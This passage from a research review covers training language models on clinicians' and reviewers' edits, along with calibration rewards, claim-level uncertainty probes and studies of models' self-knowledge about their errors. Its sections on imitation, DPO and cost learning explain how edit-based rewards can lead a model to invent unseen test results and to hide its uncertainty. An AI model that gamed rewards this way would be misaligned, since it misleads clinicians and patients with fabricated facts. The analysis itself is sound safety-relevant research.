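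One remedy is to select the labels more carefully. Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026) at Meta built Spotlight, a system that ranks the parts of an AI-written change that most need human attention (*From Code Review to Code Critique*). One pass of a language model proposes parts to check, and a second pass discards weak proposals. They tested it only against review comments that asked for a specific change, leaving out questions, praise and minor quibbles. They also dropped comments that nobody could have made from the change alone, the equivalent of ungrounded edits.

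On 298 changes, Spotlight scored 2.4 times as high as Meta's existing AI reviewer at judging whether a change needed a comment. This filtering removes many labels that have little to do with errors, but changes whose final version drew no comments still count as clean, even if reviewers missed bugs in them.

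## Clinicians' edits to AI-drafted notes: what happens when a model is trained on them

Many clinics now use ambient scribes, products that record patient visits and draft the medical note with a language model. A clinician edits the draft and signs it into the patient's record. This leaves pairs of drafts and final versions, much as post-editing does in translation. A translator works from the same source text as the translation program, but a clinician has also examined the patient, read the chart and perhaps taken a call from the laboratory.

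Suppose a draft reads "Blood tests are pending", and the clinician, who has just seen the results, changes it to "Potassium 5.6". The draft was faithful to the recording, so this is an ungrounded edit. What a model learns from it depends on how the developer uses the draft and the edited version in training.

### Three ways to train on an edit

Misra and colleagues compare imitation, preference learning and cost learning. They describe each record as a context x, a draft y and an edited version y′.

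*Imitation*, or supervised fine-tuning, maximises the average of

log P(y′ | x)

and ignores the draft.

*Preference learning* uses both versions. In a common method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a text's score depends on how much likelier the model has become to write it since training began:

score(text) = β × log(P(text | x) / P₀(text | x))

P₀ is the probability under the starting model, and β is a constant that the developer sets. Training maximises the average of log σ(score(y′) − score(y)), with the same σ as in Platt scaling. The model learns to favour the edited version over the draft, even if neither is ideal.

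*Cost learning* uses reinforcement learning to keep the predicted size of the edit small.

All three methods can teach a model to invent potassium results. In imitation, the target contains a figure that the input lacks, so the model can only learn how often clinicians add one and which values are typical. In preference learning, the version with the figure is always the preferred one.

With cost learning the incentive is less obvious. Count one for each word that the clinician inserts, deletes or replaces, and say that clinicians want a two-word result in a share p of notes. If the model leaves it out, the average cost is 2p. If the model always invents a figure, and the figure is always wrong, the clinician replaces one word in the notes that need a result and deletes two in the others:

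average cost of inventing = p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p

Inventing is cheaper whenever p is above 2/3. If clinicians overlook half of the invented figures, it is cheaper whenever p is above 0.4.

Misra and colleagues prove what each method can achieve under idealised assumptions about users. They assume that users tend to edit towards better text, and that any edit has at least a probability γ of producing the best text outright. It follows that

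distance from the best model after editing ≤ (1 − γ) × distance before editing

where the distance measures how much two models' probabilities differ. If γ is 0.3, a model that imitates the edited versions perfectly may still have 70% of the distance left to cover, and more edits of the same kind won't help. The guarantee for preference learning has no such remainder, but it requires pairs that cover the kinds of text a trained model might write. Cost learning does best when editing costs follow a simple pattern and the starting model already writes good text fairly often.

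To test this, they had a language model play the user. It had hidden preferences, such as brief bullet points for one type of article and a question-and-answer format for another. "Strong" users edited for every preference that applied, and "weak" users for a random few. Misra and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the edits and then tested it with strong users. The table gives the average number of edits per word of the draft:

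| Method | Summaries, trained on strong users | Summaries, trained on weak users | E-mails, trained on strong users | E-mails, trained on weak users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and DPO in one model | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing between the trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

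For summaries, imitation helped a lot when users had made all the edits they wanted, but hardly at all when they had made only some, as the theory predicts. No method was best everywhere. The method in the last row tries the three trained models and gradually shifts towards the one whose drafts need the least editing. Misra and colleagues recommend it because it never does much worse than the best method. Its largest shortfall was 0.159, but the single combined model's was 0.161, so the two are nearly equal. Misra and colleagues didn't run cost learning, which is hard to implement.

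The simulated users edited for style and format, and a model could infer from the article which preferences applied. But when a clinician's edit includes a potassium result, the model has no way to infer it from the input.

### How often clinicians add what the model never had

Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, examined edited ambient-scribe notes from 30,000 real visits. They divide the changes into atomic edits, each with a single reason behind it, and sort them along three lines:

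| Distinction | Example of the first kind | Example of the second kind |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical or non-clinical | "Antibiotics" becomes "vancomycin" | Paragraphs become bullet points |
| Grounded or ungrounded | The clinician adds a diagnosis that the draft left out but an earlier note contains | The clinician adds a test result that appears in none of the inputs |
| Global or personal | The clinician corrects the name of the ward | The clinician shortens "year old" to "y.o." |

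The second distinction applies only to clinical edits. It separates edits that the inputs support from ungrounded ones, which may still be correct. The third separates edits that most clinicians would make from those that reflect one person's habits.

A language model flagged 57% of the notes as containing at least one ungrounded edit. One of the researchers then checked 20 notes and confirmed 80% of the flags, which gives an estimate of 45.6% of notes (0.57 × 0.80). Because the check was so small, the confirmed share could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. That would put the estimate between 33% and 52%, and even the low figure means that ungrounded edits are routine. The calculation also leaves out ungrounded edits that the language model missed.

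Clinicians often edit AI-drafted notes for mundane reasons. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians who used an AI scribe. A recording doesn't capture a patient pointing at a sore arm, so some clinicians now describe such gestures aloud. Others add details that billing rules require but nobody mentioned. A neurosurgeon makes sure the note records enough weeks of physical therapy for an insurer to approve an operation.

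Billing edits count towards the preference-edit rate if the draft was accurate, even though they neither correct errors nor reflect taste. Other edits fix clear mistakes, as when an AI scribe recorded a spouse's organ transplant as the patient's.

The same group sorted 713 edited passages from 200 notes in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026). Tests and procedures came up in 40% of the passages, symptoms in 30% and medications in 27%. The researchers did not check whether the drafts or the edits were correct, so these figures show where clinicians make changes but not where AI scribes make errors. Most AI scribes can't read the patient's chart, so even correcting a misspelled name may be an ungrounded edit.

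### Training on raw and filtered edits

No public collection of clinicians' edits exists, so Jeong and colleagues built a partly artificial one from MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records. Three small open models used the notes from a patient's stay to draft the part of the discharge summary that describes the stay. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the content and style of the summary a clinician had written. Nurse practitioners reviewed a sample of 25 edits and found them all reasonable.

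The researchers trained each model to imitate the edited versions of its own drafts. They removed details from the clinicians' summaries that the hospital notes didn't support, then measured the models' agreement with those summaries using MEDCON, which compares the medical terms in two texts. One measure of faithfulness to the notes was an accuracy rating from 1 to 5.

| Model | MEDCON before training | MEDCON after | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after |
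|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.229 | 0.359 | 2.32 | 2.14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.253 | 0.380 | 3.39 | 1.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.290 | 0.363 | 2.92 | 1.95 |

All three models wrote summaries that were more like the clinicians' and less faithful to the notes. The same happened when Jeong and colleagues trained them on the clinicians' original summaries, without any drafts. The loss of faithfulness therefore comes from imitating people who had more information than the model, whether or not they were editing.

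The remedy was to undo the ungrounded edits before training. GPT-5.5 compared each draft with its edited version and the hospital notes, tagged every atomic edit, and reversed those that the notes didn't support. For Qwen, the researchers also tried reversing only some of them:

| Ungrounded edits reversed | MEDCON | Accuracy rating | Claims supported by the notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.253 | 3.4 | 90% |
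| None | 0.380 | 1.9 | 75% |
| 30% | 0.382 | 2.2 | 78% |
| 50% | 0.372 | 2.4 | 81% |
| 75% | 0.376 | 2.7 | 83% |
| All that GPT-5.5 found | 0.371 | 3.3 | 88% |

Filtering kept over 90% of the gain in MEDCON and restored nearly all the lost accuracy. Gemma's accuracy rating rose to about 3.2, well above its rating before training. Jeong and colleagues take the steady improvement as a sign that filtering can tolerate moderate tagging errors. But reversing three-quarters of the ungrounded edits recovered only about half of Qwen's lost accuracy, so the edits a tagger misses can still reduce accuracy a lot.

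Agreement rose mostly because the summaries included more of the clinicians' details. With filtered edits, Qwen's summaries grew from 109 words to 220, and the share of the clinicians' details they included rose from 17% to 33%. The share of Qwen's own details that matched the clinicians' summaries rose only from 27% to 32%.

Nurse practitioners also compared the trained models' summaries for ten patients with the untrained models' summaries, judging only how well the notes supported them. After training on raw edits, the summaries were worse for eight of the ten patients. With ungrounded edits filtered out, they were better for three, about equal for six and worse for one. With personal edits filtered out as well, they were better for five, equal for one and worse for four.

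The tags used by that second filter are unreliable. GPT-5.5 agreed with clinicians on 78% of edits when judging whether they were grounded, but with nurse practitioners on only 52% when judging whether they were global or personal. The sample for the second figure contained almost equal numbers of edits that GPT-5.5 had tagged each way, so random guessing would have agreed about as often. The nurse practitioners were unanimous on just 64% of these edits, which suggests that people also have trouble telling a personal habit from good practice.

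GPT-5.5 both wrote and tagged the edits, which may have made them easier to sort. When Claude Opus 4.8 did the tagging and filtering instead, Qwen trained on the result had an accuracy rating of 2.9, far better than with raw edits but below the 3.3 with GPT-5.5's filter.

A bigger doubt is whether real edits look like these. GPT-5.5's editing nearly tripled the length of Qwen's drafts, from 107 words to 305. In ordinary use, clinicians mostly cut. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found 29% fewer clinical terms in final notes than in the scribe's drafts. Those were outpatient notes rather than discharge summaries, but real edits might contain fewer additions, and a model trained on them might learn to invent less. MIMIC-III may also lack some notes that its clinicians had, which would make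 their summaries look less grounded than they were.

### Clinicians who rewrite everything and clinicians who change nothing

Translators often disagree about which words to change, and clinicians differ even in how much they edit. Cho and colleagues sorted 207 clinicians into three groups by how they changed the medical vocabulary of their drafts:

| Group | Clinicians | Average change in clinical terms | Sections with no change in terms |
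|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate editors | 175 | −19 | 5.5% |
| Heavy editors | 28 | −142 | 1.7% |
| Minimal editors | 4 | 0 | 100% |

Differences between groups of specialties were not statistically significant, so individual habits may matter more.

If everyone had written the same number of notes, the 28 heavy editors would account for more than half of the overall reduction in clinical terms. A model trained on the pooled edits would learn a good deal about the preferences of this 14% of clinicians. The minimal editors cause the opposite problem, because their untouched drafts enter the data as "kept" even if they contain errors.

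Edit rates also depend on the section of the note. Clinicians removed the largest number of everyday health terms from the patient's history, about 19 per section, compared with 5 from the test results. But histories contain far more of these terms, and clinicians removed 44% of them, compared with 73% of those in the results. An edit model predicts the chance that a particular word will change, so it would learn from these percentages rather than the counts, and might appear accurate just by recognising which section a word is in.

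### Edits to how certain a note sounds

Some edits change only how firmly the note states a diagnosis, for example by replacing "due to" with "likely due to". These edits look like direct training in calibration, since the clinician seems to be correcting the model's overconfidence.

*Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) searched 62,811 pairs of draft and final sections for 536 terms related to certainty. In rewritten passages, clinicians added hedging to 4,803 sections that had none and removed all hedging from 3,135. They made 3,440 sections less certain and 2,516 more certain. The paper concludes that clinicians tend to make drafts less certain.

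Length could explain much of this. In the sections with hedging before or after the edit, the rewritten passages grew from an average of 12.8 words to 19.8. The published totals give these rates:

hedging terms per 100 words before = 100 × 6,990 / (9,891 × 12.75) ≈ 5.5

hedging terms per 100 words after = 100 × 10,381 / (9,891 × 19.80) ≈ 5.3

So clinicians used more hedging terms because they wrote more, and the terms made up no larger a share of the text than before. The list of hedging terms also includes "or" and "if", which often have nothing to do with confidence, and eight of the ten most common substitutions involve one of these words. In the other two, clinicians changed "likely" to "possibly" (71 times) and to "possible" (20 times). These are better evidence for the researchers' conclusion because both lower the stated confidence.

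What a model learns from such a change depends on why the clinician made it. In the interviews by Guo and colleagues, one clinician complained of saying "possibly" and getting a draft that sounded definitive. The model could find that mistake by rereading the transcript. Another said that the draft states a diagnosis as confirmed unless the clinician explains aloud that the tests are meant to confirm it. If the clinician doesn't explain this, the transcript doesn't record the doubt, so an edit that adds it is ungrounded.

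A third reason is legal caution. One specialist writes "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" for protection in case the patient turns out to have it. A primary care clinician said that notes can't state that diabetes caused a patient's neuropathy, only that it is the likely cause. Suppose 100 drafts state that diabetes was the cause, and 97 are correct. If clinicians soften all 100, the edit likelihood is 100%, but only 3% of the statements are false. A model trained on these edits would learn how clinicians word notes about neuropathy. To learn how often "likely" diagnoses prove correct, it would need data on what happened to the patients, and neither study followed them up.

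A scribe's confidence also differs from the doctor's, because it concerns whether the note records what the doctor said. "Low suspicion for lupus" expresses the doctor's doubt about the disease. The scribe may be almost certain that the doctor said so, or may have misheard the name of the disease. Softening the sentence would misreport the doctor in the first case and hide the mishearing in the second.

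### Learning where the edits fall

Jeong and colleagues trained models to write the edited text. They did not train an edit model, which would suffer less from some of the problems they found.

A model can't work out a potassium result it never received, but it could learn that clinicians often replace "Blood tests are pending" with a result. If they do so 70% of the time, a model that imitates them will tend to make up results at about that rate. An edit model can instead show a 70% chance of replacement beside the sentence without inventing a result, and the application can leave a blank for the clinician to fill in, like the placeholders that Zhu and colleagues used for code. Ungrounded edits should therefore be kept in an edit model's training data, even though they harm a model that writes notes.

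Ungrounded edits need a separate label from grounded ones. Suppose one sentence has a 30% chance of a grounded edit and another has a 30% chance of an ungrounded one. Only the first figure is evidence that the model mishandled its input. The model might fix the first sentence by rereading the notes, but it would have to ask the clinician about the second. A developer could train an edit model to predict the two kinds separately, using tags like those of Jeong and colleagues, though errors in the tags would blur the distinction. Because many ungrounded edits are additions, the edit model would also have to label the gaps between words, as translation researchers do.

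This works only if the missing facts tend to belong in predictable places. A patient might call after the visit to report a new allergy, which the clinician then adds to the note. If that happens with one note in a hundred and nothing in the visit hints at it, the best an edit model can do is assign every note a 1% chance of that edit.

Personal edits remain a problem. Telling the edit model who the clinician is would improve its predictions, but might not improve its warnings about errors. For one of the four clinicians who made minimal edits, a well-calibrated model would give every word an almost 0% chance of being changed, even the wrong ones. To warn about errors, it would have to predict what a thorough reviewer would change, regardless of who is reading the draft.

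Any error a clinician misses stays in the training data, because a filter can undo edits but can't add corrections that nobody made. *For the record* (2026), a review of research on ambient scribes, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions may be especially hard to catch, since the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there.

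The artificial discharge summaries can't show how serious this is. GPT-5.5 was told to add every detail from the clinician's summary that the draft lacked, so its edits never overlook that kind of omission. It was also told to keep specific findings that appeared only in the draft, and it didn't see the hospital notes. An invented finding would therefore normally stay unless the clinician's summary contradicted it. An edit model trained on this data would learn to expect corrections for omissions but not for many invented findings. Comparing every statement in the draft with the hospital notes could expose those findings, but the resulting labels would be judgments of correctness rather than records of edits.

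## Training a model directly on whether it was right

Trivia questions have known answers, so a program can grade a model's replies without an editor. This grading catches errors that users would miss, and it doesn't penalize replies that users would change only for taste.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used such marks to teach Anthropic's models of the time which questions they could answer. Their questions came from TriviaQA, a large trivia collection:

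1. The model answers each question 30 times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. A program compares every answer with the reference answer.
3. If 20 of the 30 are right, the question enters the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know".
4. The researchers add a small extra output to the model and train the whole model so that this output predicts the label.

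They call the output P(IK), the probability that "I know". The model computes it from the question alone, before it answers. For the question in step 3, the best forecast is 20/30, or 0.67.

The largest model (52 billion parameters) had a well-calibrated P(IK) on new trivia questions. Kadavath and colleagues then tested it on other tasks and compared it with a version trained on the first four tasks in this table. Neither version was trained on the last task.

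| Task | Area under ROC curve, trivia training only | Brier score | Area, training on four tasks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Completing a story | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| School maths problems | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.12 |

A model trained only on trivia was good at ranking arithmetic questions by how likely it was to be right, but the probabilities it gave were wrong, and rescaling could largely correct them. It did much worse on story completion, where it gave low probabilities to everything. Its Brier score there was 0.43, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always giving 50%.

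P(IK) also changed with the information in the input. It was 18% for a question about which state founded a rodeo hall of fame in 2013. It rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about Idaho's hall of fame before the question, although the training had included no such articles. The e-mail assistant from the first section would need a signal like this for the meeting time.

### A reward for honest confidence

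Many current models learn to reason by reinforcement learning. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program gives it 1 point if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lucky guess gets the same score as a well-founded answer, and the training doesn't reward the model for expressing doubt.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q along with its answer, and change the reward to

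reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted term is the Brier score of a single prediction. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating the true probability. If p = 0.6, the model earns an average of 0.36 by stating 60% confidence, 0.27 by stating 90% and 0.20 by stating 100%. Because p² rises with p, the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

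Some other rules that reward honest probabilities would spoil the second incentive. The logarithmic score is one. With it, the average reward for an honest forecast is

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

An answer with an even chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A nonsensical answer with a stated confidence of 0% earns 0, so the reward favors nonsense over an answer that is right half the time. With the Brier term, the first answer earns 0.25 and the nonsensical one still earns 0.

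Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but for two-thirds of the questions the researchers had removed one or both of the necessary ones.

| Training | Accuracy | Area under ROC curve | ECE | Accuracy on six other datasets | Area | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
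| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Reward with the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The model rewarded only for right answers got 37% of the questions wrong and had an ECE of 0.37, which is what we would expect if its stated confidence were always 100%. Adding the Brier term lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point and removed nearly all the miscalibration on this kind of question.

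The ECE of 0.03 makes the result look better than it is. Stating 62% for every question would give a Brier score of about 0.235, and the trained model scored 0.21, so its Brier skill score was only about 0.1. Some of that improvement may also come from detecting that a paragraph was missing, which is useful but easier than detecting a mistake in its own reasoning. On the six other datasets, its ECE was still 0.21.

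*RL-ARC* (2026) builds on this reward. It has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer, and uses both in training.

### The same reward with edits in place of errors

The calculation works for any yes-or-no outcome. Let c be 1 if the user leaves the text unchanged and 0 if the user edits it. The best policy is then to write the text users are most likely to leave unchanged, and to state the true probability that they will.

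Suppose the assistant is unsure when the meeting starts. If it writes "at 3 pm", it will often be wrong, but people will rarely notice, so this wording has the same rates as token A from the first section. It could instead write "in the afternoon", which has token B's rates because it is nearly always right but people often reword it.

| | Probability of being right | Best average reward, correctness labels | Probability of being left unchanged | Best average reward, edit labels |
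|---|---|---|---|---|
| "at 3 pm" | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.948 | 0.90 |
| "in the afternoon" | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.74 |

Training on correctness labels favours "in the afternoon" with 95% confidence, while training on edit labels favours "at 3 pm" with the same confidence. Both figures are calibrated, but the second predicts whether the user will edit the text. If the model wrote "at 3 pm" and stated the 60% chance that the hour was right, its edit reward would fall from 0.90 to 0.78. Training on that reward would therefore push the model away from stating the 60% figure, which is more useful.

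### Finding the doubtful claim in a long answer

One confidence for a whole answer doesn't tell the reader which part to check. In the sentence "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901", only the year is wrong; she won in 1903. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SpanUQ*, trained a probe that gives each claim in an answer its own uncertainty. They had no reference answer for every claim, so they took their labels from disagreement between a model's own answers:

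1. Qwen3-14B writes a main answer to each of 20,000 prompts, then 20 more answers with some randomness.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 splits the main answer into separate claims and marks where each one appears in the text.
3. Claude checks each claim against the 20 other answers and records whether each answer supports it, contradicts it or doesn't mention it.
4. The label is the share of contradictions among the answers that take a position.

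If 12 of the 20 answers mention the year of the prize and 9 of those give a different year, the label is 9/12, or 0.75.

This takes nearly 6 million verdicts for about 293,000 claims, and Zhang and colleagues repeated the process for each of the five models they tested. The trained probe reads the activations from three middle layers of the language model and has 32 slots, each of which can output the start, end and uncertainty of one claim. Two slots can cover overlapping claims. Running the probe adds less than 3% to the time the language model takes to process the text.

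Its area under the ROC curve was between 0.91 and 0.94 for identifying claims contradicted by at least half of the samples with a position. Token entropy scored between 0.57 and 0.60. Asking Qwen3-14B whether its claims were true scored only 0.53, because the model leaned towards "True" for 94% of them.

Those scores measure how well the probe predicts contradictions between samples. To compare the labels with the facts, five independent annotators checked 2,000 of Qwen3-14B's claims against outside sources:

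| Share of samples contradicting the claim | Claims | Wrong according to the annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 1,562 | 5.8% |
| 20% to 40% | 122 | 36.1% |
| 40% to 60% | 66 | 47.0% |
| 60% to 80% | 81 | 72.8% |
| 80% or more | 169 | 87.6% |

Contradictions are a good sign of error. But the first row has so many claims that it contains about 91 of the 373 wrong ones, or a quarter. These errors resemble the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied, because Qwen usually repeated them whenever it mentioned the subject.

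The samples can all miss the same error, like a group of editors with a shared blind spot. If we count a claim as changed when at least half of the samples contradict it, they change 61% of the wrong claims and 4% of the correct ones.

The annotators' judgments also allow a fairer test of the probe. Removing the 20% of claims that the probe rated most uncertain reduced the error rate from 18.6% to 10.5%. About half of the removed claims were therefore wrong, and these errors made up 55% of the total. The second-best method left an error rate of 12.8%, even though the researchers had given it the correct boundaries of each claim.

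Each annotator received a $100 gift card for checking 400 claims, or 25 cents per claim. Checking all 293,000 claims at that rate would cost about $73,000. The rate is low for work that requires an outside source for every judgment, but a large company could probably afford human labels for general knowledge.

### Expert labels for clinical summaries

Checking a medical text requires medical training. *Reverse Probing* (Xiao, Soni and Wang, 2026) used 200 summaries of hospital stays, half written by doctors and half by a language model. Two trained medical experts had marked every passage that the hospital record didn't support, about 400 in all. Xiao, Soni and Wang call such annotation slow, costly and hard to scale, and they know of no other public collections of clinical summaries that have it.

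Their method runs a language model over a finished summary twice, once with the hospital record in its input and once without. It then compares the two runs at each token. One of the comparisons is

gain = log P(token | record and earlier text) − log P(token | earlier text)

Adding a record that lists the drug metoprolol might raise the probability of that word from 0.01 to 0.60, a gain of about 4.1 in natural log probability, while the probability of an invented drug might stay at 0.01. A classifier combines hundreds of such measurements to predict the experts' marks. The most useful measurement was the change in the combined raw scores of all possible next tokens when the record was added. The second most useful was the average probability of the neighbouring tokens.

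Mistral-7B gave the best results of the six models they tried. The figures are average precision:

| Summaries | Share of tokens marked by experts | Best of eight existing methods | Reverse Probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by doctors | 7.3% | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| Written by a language model | 2.1% | 0.21 | 0.31 |

Ranking the tokens at random would give a score about equal to the share of tokens that were marked. Most of the existing methods never used the experts' marks, so much of the improvement on the doctors' summaries may come from the labels rather than the new measurements. The improvement was smaller on machine-written text, the kind that an AI scribe produces, though experts had marked only about 114 passages of this text.

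These labels also don't distinguish unsupported statements from wrong ones, which is the same problem that ungrounded edits cause. A doctor may correctly mention something that the record omits. That could be why the experts marked over three times as much of the doctors' text as of the machine's.

The six models didn't write the summaries they read, so the results don't show whether a model has any special information about its own errors.

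### Does a model know more about its errors than an outsider?

A model can predict many of its errors by recognising which questions are hard for everyone, and that is enough for self-knowledge as defined in the first section. A stricter standard is *privileged access*, meaning information about a model's errors that an outsider can't get from the same text. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) gives the basic test, which is whether a model judges itself better than another model does when both receive the same prompt and output. If the test involves training, both models must also learn from the same record of right and wrong answers.

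Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran this test with Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Both models learned to predict from the question alone whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. When the models could also see the answers, Qwen judged both its own answers and Llama's more accurately than Llama did, probably because Qwen knew more of the correct answers.

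The tie on questions alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because Llama got 78.3% of MMLU right, so a program that always predicted "correct" would have done about as well as either model. They got more convincing evidence by training Qwen3-8B to predict when Gemma3-27B would be right. The area under the ROC curve was 0.81 when Qwen learned from Gemma's record alone, and 0.87 when it learned from the records of eight models, including Gemma. Much of what predicts one model's errors evidently applies to other models too.

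In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue that this overlap can hide privileged access. The models they studied were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe on Llama's activations can predict Qwen's success fairly well by predicting Llama's. To remove this shortcut, they trained probes on all the questions but tested them only on those where one model was right and the other wrong.

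On these questions, probes on a model's own activations did about 5% better than probes on another model's. The advantage appeared for all three models on all three factual datasets, and it was larger in deeper layers. Ashuach and colleagues think the activations reflect whether the model has retrieved a fact from memory. They found no advantage in mathematics.

The test puts the outside probe at a disadvantage, because any sign that the other model will succeed is now misleading. On the ordinary mix of factual questions, outside probes did as well as the model's own probe for two of the three models. So the privileged information seems to exist, but it would rarely matter in practice.

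Kadavath and colleagues found a similar hint in 2022 with two models trained on different data. On questions that only the first model could answer, its average P(IK) was 0.46 and the second model's was 0.41. On questions that only the second could answer, the first model's average was 0.41 and the second's was 0.48.

Models may also be worse at judging their own work than other models are. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models checked wrong answers to questions about medical images. All six accepted their own wrong answers more often than those of other models, even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how easily each model's errors passed. If a false belief leads a model to a wrong answer, the same belief will probably affect its check. A review by a different model may therefore be more useful than a second review by the same one. *When Does a Second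 Model Help?* (2026) reports that two reviews by the same model shared 52% of their findings, compared with 37% to 46% for reviews by different models.

These results are compatible if a model's activations contain information that doesn't appear in its output. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found that a model's activations carried more information about its accuracy than its stated confidence did. A probe might therefore detect a sign of error that the model doesn't use when it checks an answer. That alone wouldn't be privileged access, since another model's activations might contain the same sign.

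Studies of whether models can predict their own behaviour, rather than their errors, are also divided. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models received a record of their own past behaviour and predicted how they would act in new situations. Their predictions correlated with their actual behaviour at 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same records correlated at 0.28. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models on data about themselves and about each other, and found that each model predicted its own behaviour only as well as the other model did. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found no consistent advantage for models predicting themselves.

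On the other side, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared models' explanations of their own answers with explanations by models from other families that had given the same answers. A model's own explanations were more helpful for predicting what it would do next. Some of the models could draw on their private reasoning, but the advantage also held for Gemma 3 models, which don't produce any.

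### Training on edits, then testing for errors

None of the experiments described so far trains a writing model on the places where people edited its drafts and then tests whether it can find its own errors. The closest experiments each did only part of this. Misra and colleagues trained the writing model on edits but measured how much editing its later drafts needed. Jeong and colleagues measured whether trained models wrote more unsupported statements but didn't ask the models to identify them. Gros and Devanbu predicted which lines of code had to change, but their probes didn't change the writing model.

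A direct test could use one set of drafts and four predictors:

1. the writing model before any training on edits
2. a copy trained to predict where people edited the drafts
3. a copy trained on errors that independent checkers found in them
4. a different model trained on the same edits as the first copy

All four would then rate new drafts in which checkers had marked the errors without seeing the edits. The text that editors left unchanged would be the most informative. If the edit-trained copy rates wrong passages there as more doubtful than correct ones, and distinguishes them better than it did before training, it has learned something about errors that its editors missed. If it also does better than the different model, some of that knowledge may come from privileged access.

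There is some reason to expect it to succeed. P(IK) was trained on trivia and still ranked arithmetic questions well, so a model that learns to signal doubt about errors people catch might also signal doubt about errors they miss. But the trivia data contained no arithmetic, whereas an editing record includes the missed errors and labels every one of them "kept".
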